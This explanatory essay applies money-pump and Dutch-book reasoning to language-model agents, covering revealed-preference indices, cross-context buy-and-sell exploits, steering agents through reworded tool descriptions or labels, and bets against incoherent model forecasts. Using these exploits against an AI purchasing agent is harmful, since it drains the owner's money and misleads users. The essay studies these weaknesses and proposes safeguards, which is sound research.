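In the two-budget example with a CCEI of 0.8, the agent pays 10 for (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and 10 for (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 8 at the other round's prices. If the two price lists keep alternating, a trader can buy each bundle for 8, store it until the prices change, and sell it to the agent for 10. The trader gains 4 for every 20 the agent spends.

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this gain into a score. For a cycle of n rounds that violates GARP, the money pump index is

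Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where xₖ is the bundle the agent bought at prices pₖ, and the bundle after xₙ is x₁ again. In the example, this is (2 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.2.

The trader doesn't make this agent poorer, because the agent would have spent 20 on the same two bundles anyway. The trader collects the 4 that the agent could have saved by buying each bundle in the other round. A positive index therefore measures a saving that the agent missed and someone else might collect.

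The money pump index can be high even when the CCEI is 1, the score for perfect consistency. In one version of an example by Echenique and colleagues, an agent makes three purchases that form a cycle. It spends 0.1 in each of the first two rounds, exactly what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost. In the third round it spends 1, when the next bundle would have cost 0.01. The CCEI is 1 because any cut to the first two budgets, however small, breaks the cycle. The money pump index is 0.99 / 1.2, or about 0.83. A high CCEI therefore doesn't guarantee that little money is at stake, at least when the data include exact ties.

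Longer experiments contain many overlapping cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three violating cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 and an average of about 0.19. Each of Chen and colleagues' runs has 25 rounds, which allow over a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Calculating the exact average is impractical for large datasets, so Kader estimates it from a random sample of cycles. A trader needs only the most profitable cycle, which a fast algorithm can find.

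A positive index in real data may also come from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues studied two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households, and 396 of them violated GARP. The index was typically around 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. But the researchers could not rule out that these households were rational and that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations. A trader who acted on those records might have gained nothing. The researchers describe the trader as fictional, useful for measuring inconsistency whether or not anyone could make the trades.

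### Gains from an agent that passes GARP

Passing GARP doesn't rule out such gains. Suppose an agent buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1), spending 2, and (3, 3) at prices (2, 2), spending 12. GARP holds because (3, 3) would have cost 6 at the first prices, and the agent spent only 2 there. A trader who can deal at both price lists and supplies both purchases still gains 6, by buying (3, 3) for 6 at the first prices and selling it to the agent for 12 at the second.

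| Round | Trader sells to the agent | Trader buys in the market | Trader's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) for 2 | (3, 3) for 6 | −4 |
| 2 | (3, 3) for 12 | (1, 1) for 4 | +8 |

The trader gains 4 and ends with the same stock as before. The agent could have kept that 4 by buying each bundle in the other round, which would have cost 10 instead of 14.

The example is a variation on one by Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*. They explain that GARP excludes only the pumps in which the trader never loses money in any round. The stricter condition, cyclical monotonicity, excludes them all. It requires

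Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0

for every cycle of rounds, whether or not the agent could have afforded the other bundles. Here the sum is −4 + 8 = 4, so the condition fails.

The difference between the two conditions lies in the value of money. With λ again as the rough value of one more unit of money in a round, Afriat's inequalities for this example are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 8λ₂.

Together they require λ₁ ≥ 2λ₂, so money must be worth at least twice as much to the agent in round 1 as in round 2. GARP allows this, but cyclical monotonicity requires the same λ in every round. If λ is constant, adding Afriat's inequalities around any cycle cancels the utilities and leaves the condition above. The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing U(x) − p·x, its utility from the goods minus what it spends on them.

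Violating the stricter condition isn't necessarily a mistake. Lanier and colleagues point out that the two goods could be ones people buy more of during a holiday, despite the higher prices. A trader who stocks up before the holiday and sells during it makes money from sensible customers. The same applies to the coffee roaster that buys more beans just before a festival.

Budget tests on language models provide little evidence about this kind of gain, because the income usually stays the same. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to GPT-3.5's choices about food and about payments to two people. Under that function, a larger budget buys more of both goods in the same proportions. A chooser like that satisfies cyclical monotonicity whenever its income is fixed, because if we measure its utility on a logarithmic scale, an extra unit of money is worth 1/m at an income of m, whatever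 the prices. A trader could exploit such a chooser in this way only if its budget changed between rounds, and GPT-3.5 had 100 points in every round of that experiment.

### Selling in one context and buying back in another

Suppose a model values one unit of X at 1 unit of Y in context 1 and at 2.47 units of Y in context 2. In context 2, a trader offers it one X for 2.4 Y, and the model accepts because it values X at slightly more than that. In context 1, the trader offers 1.1 Y to buy the X back, and the model accepts because it values X at only 1 Y there. It ends the round with the same amount of X and 1.3 Y less. The trades don't change its preferences, so the trader can repeat the round.

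A consistency test within either context would miss inconsistency between the two. Echenique's example of a shopper with two selves shows how large the resulting loss can be. One self pays 1 for a bundle that costs 0.6 at the other self's prices, and the other pays 1 for a bundle that costs 0.8 at the first self's prices. A trader who supplied both bundles would gain 0.6 of the 2 the shopper spends, a money pump index of 0.3.

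The factor of 2.47 comes from the spread across all five contexts in Trhlik and colleagues' writing experiments. If actual exchange rates differed by a factor of only 1.55, the typical change between two contexts, a trader could sell X for 1.5 Y and buy it back for 1.1 Y, gaining 0.4 Y a round before fees.

### Conditions for the trade

X and Y have to exist in both contexts, and many measured preferences don't meet this condition. A model can rank saving lives in one country above saving lives in another, but nobody can sell the model a saved life and buy it back. Similarly, GPT-5.2's judgments of three moral violations formed a cycle, but to exploit it a trader would have to own the violations, swap one for another and charge for each swap. Such a cycle isn't a money pump, but it can still do harm. The model's advice might be unreliable, and a user could get a different verdict by changing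 which two cases to compare.

Exploitation also requires that the agent hold the goods and have permission both to buy and to sell. Most shopping agents don't meet these conditions. Once an agent has bought a washing machine for someone, a seller who overcharged it has no way to buy the machine back cheaply. The models that ran coffee roasters came closer, since they held cash and stock and could negotiate with the other firms. But each roaster's instructions stayed the same throughout a run, so a trader would have had no second context to use.

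Even with the right goods, the trader must control or predict the context. In the writing experiments, the first line of the prompt set the context, and a developer or user normally writes that line. An outside seller writes only its own messages and listings. The seller could still exploit a difference between contexts if the agent's work followed a timetable, or if the seller could choose which of a company's departments to approach.

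A trader who approaches different departments may not make anyone worse off. Suppose the trader buys X for 1.1 Y from an agent that works for a discount shop, then sells it for 2.4 Y to an agent that works for a hospital. Both agents are better off by their own preferences, even if both run on the same model, so the trader is acting as an ordinary merchant. This becomes exploitation when one owner bears the results of both trades and has no reason to value X differently in the two contexts.

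An agent that can see its last trade can easily defend itself by refusing to sell X for less than half of what it just paid. Models often start a new session without any record of earlier ones, but their owner's accounts would still show the balance falling by 1.3 Y a round while the stock of X stayed the same. The owner would probably notice a repeated loss of more than half the purchase price before long, though a small loss might go unnoticed for a long time.

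Random variation slows the trade but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the context has no effect and the model's value for X is a fresh random draw between 1 and 2.47 Y each time it gets an offer. An offer to sell at 2.4 succeeds about one time in 21, and an offer to buy at 1.1 about one time in 15, so a full round takes about 36 offers instead of two. The trader gains more per offer with less extreme prices. Selling at 2 and buying at 1.5 gains 0.5 Y in about six offers. The trader loses nothing here when an offer is refused, so an agent whose values vary randomly can also lose money steadily if it responds to unlimited offers.

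Noise causes a different problem for a trader who relies on published measurements. The largest of five noisy estimates will be well above the smallest even if the true rate never changes. If the trader treats that gap as real and sets prices just inside it, the model could refuse almost every offer.

### Steering by description

A seller can exploit a model by rewriting a product description, even when none of these conditions hold. GPT-4.1 called a tool with an assertively worded description several times as often as an otherwise identical tool, and by one estimate an "Overall Pick" label let a seller charge Claude Sonnet 4 92% more without losing sales. The seller can profit from a single sale without buying anything back, and a record of past trades gives little protection when every sale is to a different customer.

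An agent can also be exploited without having inconsistent preferences. Even if it ranks products perfectly by quality and price, it can still believe a false claim about quality. And if it ranks two tools equally and chooses between them based on how they are worded, it loses nothing by its own ranking, but the user may pay more or receive a worse service.

In a money pump, the agent ends up with something it ranks below what it had, so a consistency test could in principle predict the loss. The user loses too if the agent is trading with the user's money. Steering calls for different safeguards, such as checking claims about a tool against its past performance or capping the price. A company that tested its purchasing agent only for preference cycles could miss steering, which is the easier attack.

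### Evidence of money pumps and Dutch books

Chadwick and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim about real models. According to Andrews, they observe that language models' intransitive preferences are directly exploitable through money pumps, and their incoherent probabilities through Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss whatever happens. Andrews gives no figure for how much a trader could extract. Constructing a money pump from a model's stated preferences is also weaker evidence of exploitability than completing one against an agent that holds money, because the agent could refuse a trade that it accepted in a survey.

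*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues more broadly that next-word predictors are exploitable in principle. According to the paper, choosing the most likely description of an action after a prompt is structurally different from choosing an action for its value, so their preferences are guaranteed to be intransitive. The paper presents this exploitability as an opportunity for people to control AI systems safely.

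Such a guarantee can't apply to every set of choices, since a next-word predictor that always split its budget evenly would never violate GARP. At most, it could mean that a cycle exists somewhere among all the choices the model might face. A trader would still have to find that cycle, and it would have to involve things the trader can sell. The Llama models that Song and colleagues tested on gambles rarely had cycles clear enough to detect, but all the violations the researchers found were in the chat and instruction-following versions, which people normally use.

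Some studies look for the preference cycles that a money pump would need. *Incoherent Values?* tests for the pattern A+ > A > B > A+, where A+ is an improved version of A. A model with these preferences would swap A+ for B and then B for A, losing the improvement in two trades. The study concludes that language models are still some way from being fully coherent agents. This is evidence that they are vulnerable to a money pump, but it doesn't demonstrate an attack.

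Researchers have measured Dutch books in much more detail. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within a given range. The models saw the previous 60 days of returns and answered each question in a separate session. The researchers treated the answers as betting odds and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

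In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each separate event and sell a third of a unit on the combined event. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the difference, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

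For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average guaranteed profit was 0.2% of the stake, and the profit was at least 1% on 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at nearly 20%. Rounding can't explain even the lowest of these averages, because it could produce a profit of at most 0.005%. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

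Adding questions about two stocks together increased the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.24 percentage points. Part of such an increase is automatic, because adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit. But Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern when they kept the number of questions fixed and varied how closely the events were related.

Context had a large effect here too. Adding a news headline to the prompt substantially increased the incoherence, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. Someone who could insert text into a model's prompt might therefore be able to bet against it more profitably than its ordinary answers would allow.

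But nobody could trade on these forecasts, and the models never agreed to bet. Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of incoherence rather than as financial returns. A model that gives a probability of 0.4 might still reject a bet at the corresponding odds.

The results concern beliefs, not preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that Dutch book arguments place no constraints on an agent's preferences. A purchasing agent could have coherent probabilities for late deliveries from three suppliers and still prefer the first supplier to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Another could rank the suppliers consistently while giving a late delivery and an on-time delivery probabilities that add up to 1.2. So a high guaranteed profit in the stock experiment doesn't predict that a model will accept the cross-context trade. One cause of both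 vulnerabilities is that a model answering in separate sessions can't check its answers against each other.

An earlier paper, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), reported that ChatGPT failed to recognize when two sentences meant the same thing, which left it open to Dutch books. For example, if a model gives one sentence a probability of 0.4 and an equivalent sentence 0.6, a bettor who can bet at those odds can bet on the first and against the second, and profit whether the sentences are true or false.

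### Can an agent escape by thinking ahead?

Philosophers have long used money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Suppose an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $5 to have A rather than B. It currently has a contract with A. A trader offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A for $5. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with A again, but $5 poorer.

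One reply is that an agent that foresees the trades can refuse those that would lead to a loss. It knows that if it accepts B, it will then pay $5 to return to A. It prefers C to having A and $5 less, so it accepts C, refuses B and pays nothing.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight defeats this version, but describes another in which foresight causes the loss. The agent again starts with A and knows in advance which offers are coming:

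1. It can pay $5 to keep A, which ends the offers.
2. If it refuses, it can switch to B, which also ends the offers.
3. If it refuses again, it can switch to C. If it refuses this too, it keeps A for free.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would switch to C because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it is therefore effectively choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first, it is effectively choosing between B and paying $5 to keep A, and it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't refuse them. Gustafsson adds that a longer series of offers could cost such an agent over $1 million, provided that a small payment in either direction doesn't change its preferences.

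Critics can reply that the first choice was reasonable, given what the agent would do later. Gustafsson agrees, and says he is criticizing the cyclic preferences that put the agent in this position. Critics can also reply that the agent might care about how it got an outcome, so that "A after paying for something I already had" differs from "A with $5 less". This reply has the same problem as treating every new tool description as a new option, so critics who use it need a rule for which parts of the history may count.

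An agent could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Gustafsson argues that this approach has serious problems as a theory of rational choice. It is much more attractive as a practical safeguard, because the owner of a purchasing agent can forbid it to pay for what it already has. The agent's preferences would still be cyclic, but this trader couldn't profit from them.

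The philosophical argument also sets a higher standard than a real trader needs to meet. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, because an agent can lose to someone better informed without being irrational. The philosopher Rabinowicz likewise describes an exploiter who knows no more than the agent. A real trader can keep the next offer secret. The simple version of the pump would be enough to exploit an agent that has cyclic preferences and considers each offer separately. The agent would still lose money, though its loss would be weaker evidence that its preferences are irrational.

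These arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed while it trades, but a language model's preferences may not. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) used preference cycles in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to examine whether models would change their preferences on reflection. They report more instability with greater scale and capability, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. A model that revised its ranking after noticing a cycle might refuse the final trade, and the trader would then have to sell the goods to someone else.

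Gustafsson's agent has one set of cyclic preferences, whereas the agent in the cross-context trade has two orderly sets and switches between them. Foresight protects this second agent from the simple trade, because if it knows in context 2 that it will later sell X for 1.1 Y, it won't give up 2.4 Y for X now.

But the same foresight can cost the agent money if it already holds X. In context 2, it values X at 2.47 Y but predicts that it will sell X for 1.1 Y once the context changes. The trader offers to cancel that future purchase for a fee of 1.3 Y. If the agent pays, it keeps X and is left with a net value of 1.17 Y by its context 2 valuation, which is more than the 1.1 Y it expects from the sale. So it pays 1.3 Y to keep something it already had, the same amount it would have lost in the original trade. A standing instruction never to sell X for less than 2.4 Y would remove the reason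 to pay the fee, provided that the model followed the instruction in both contexts.
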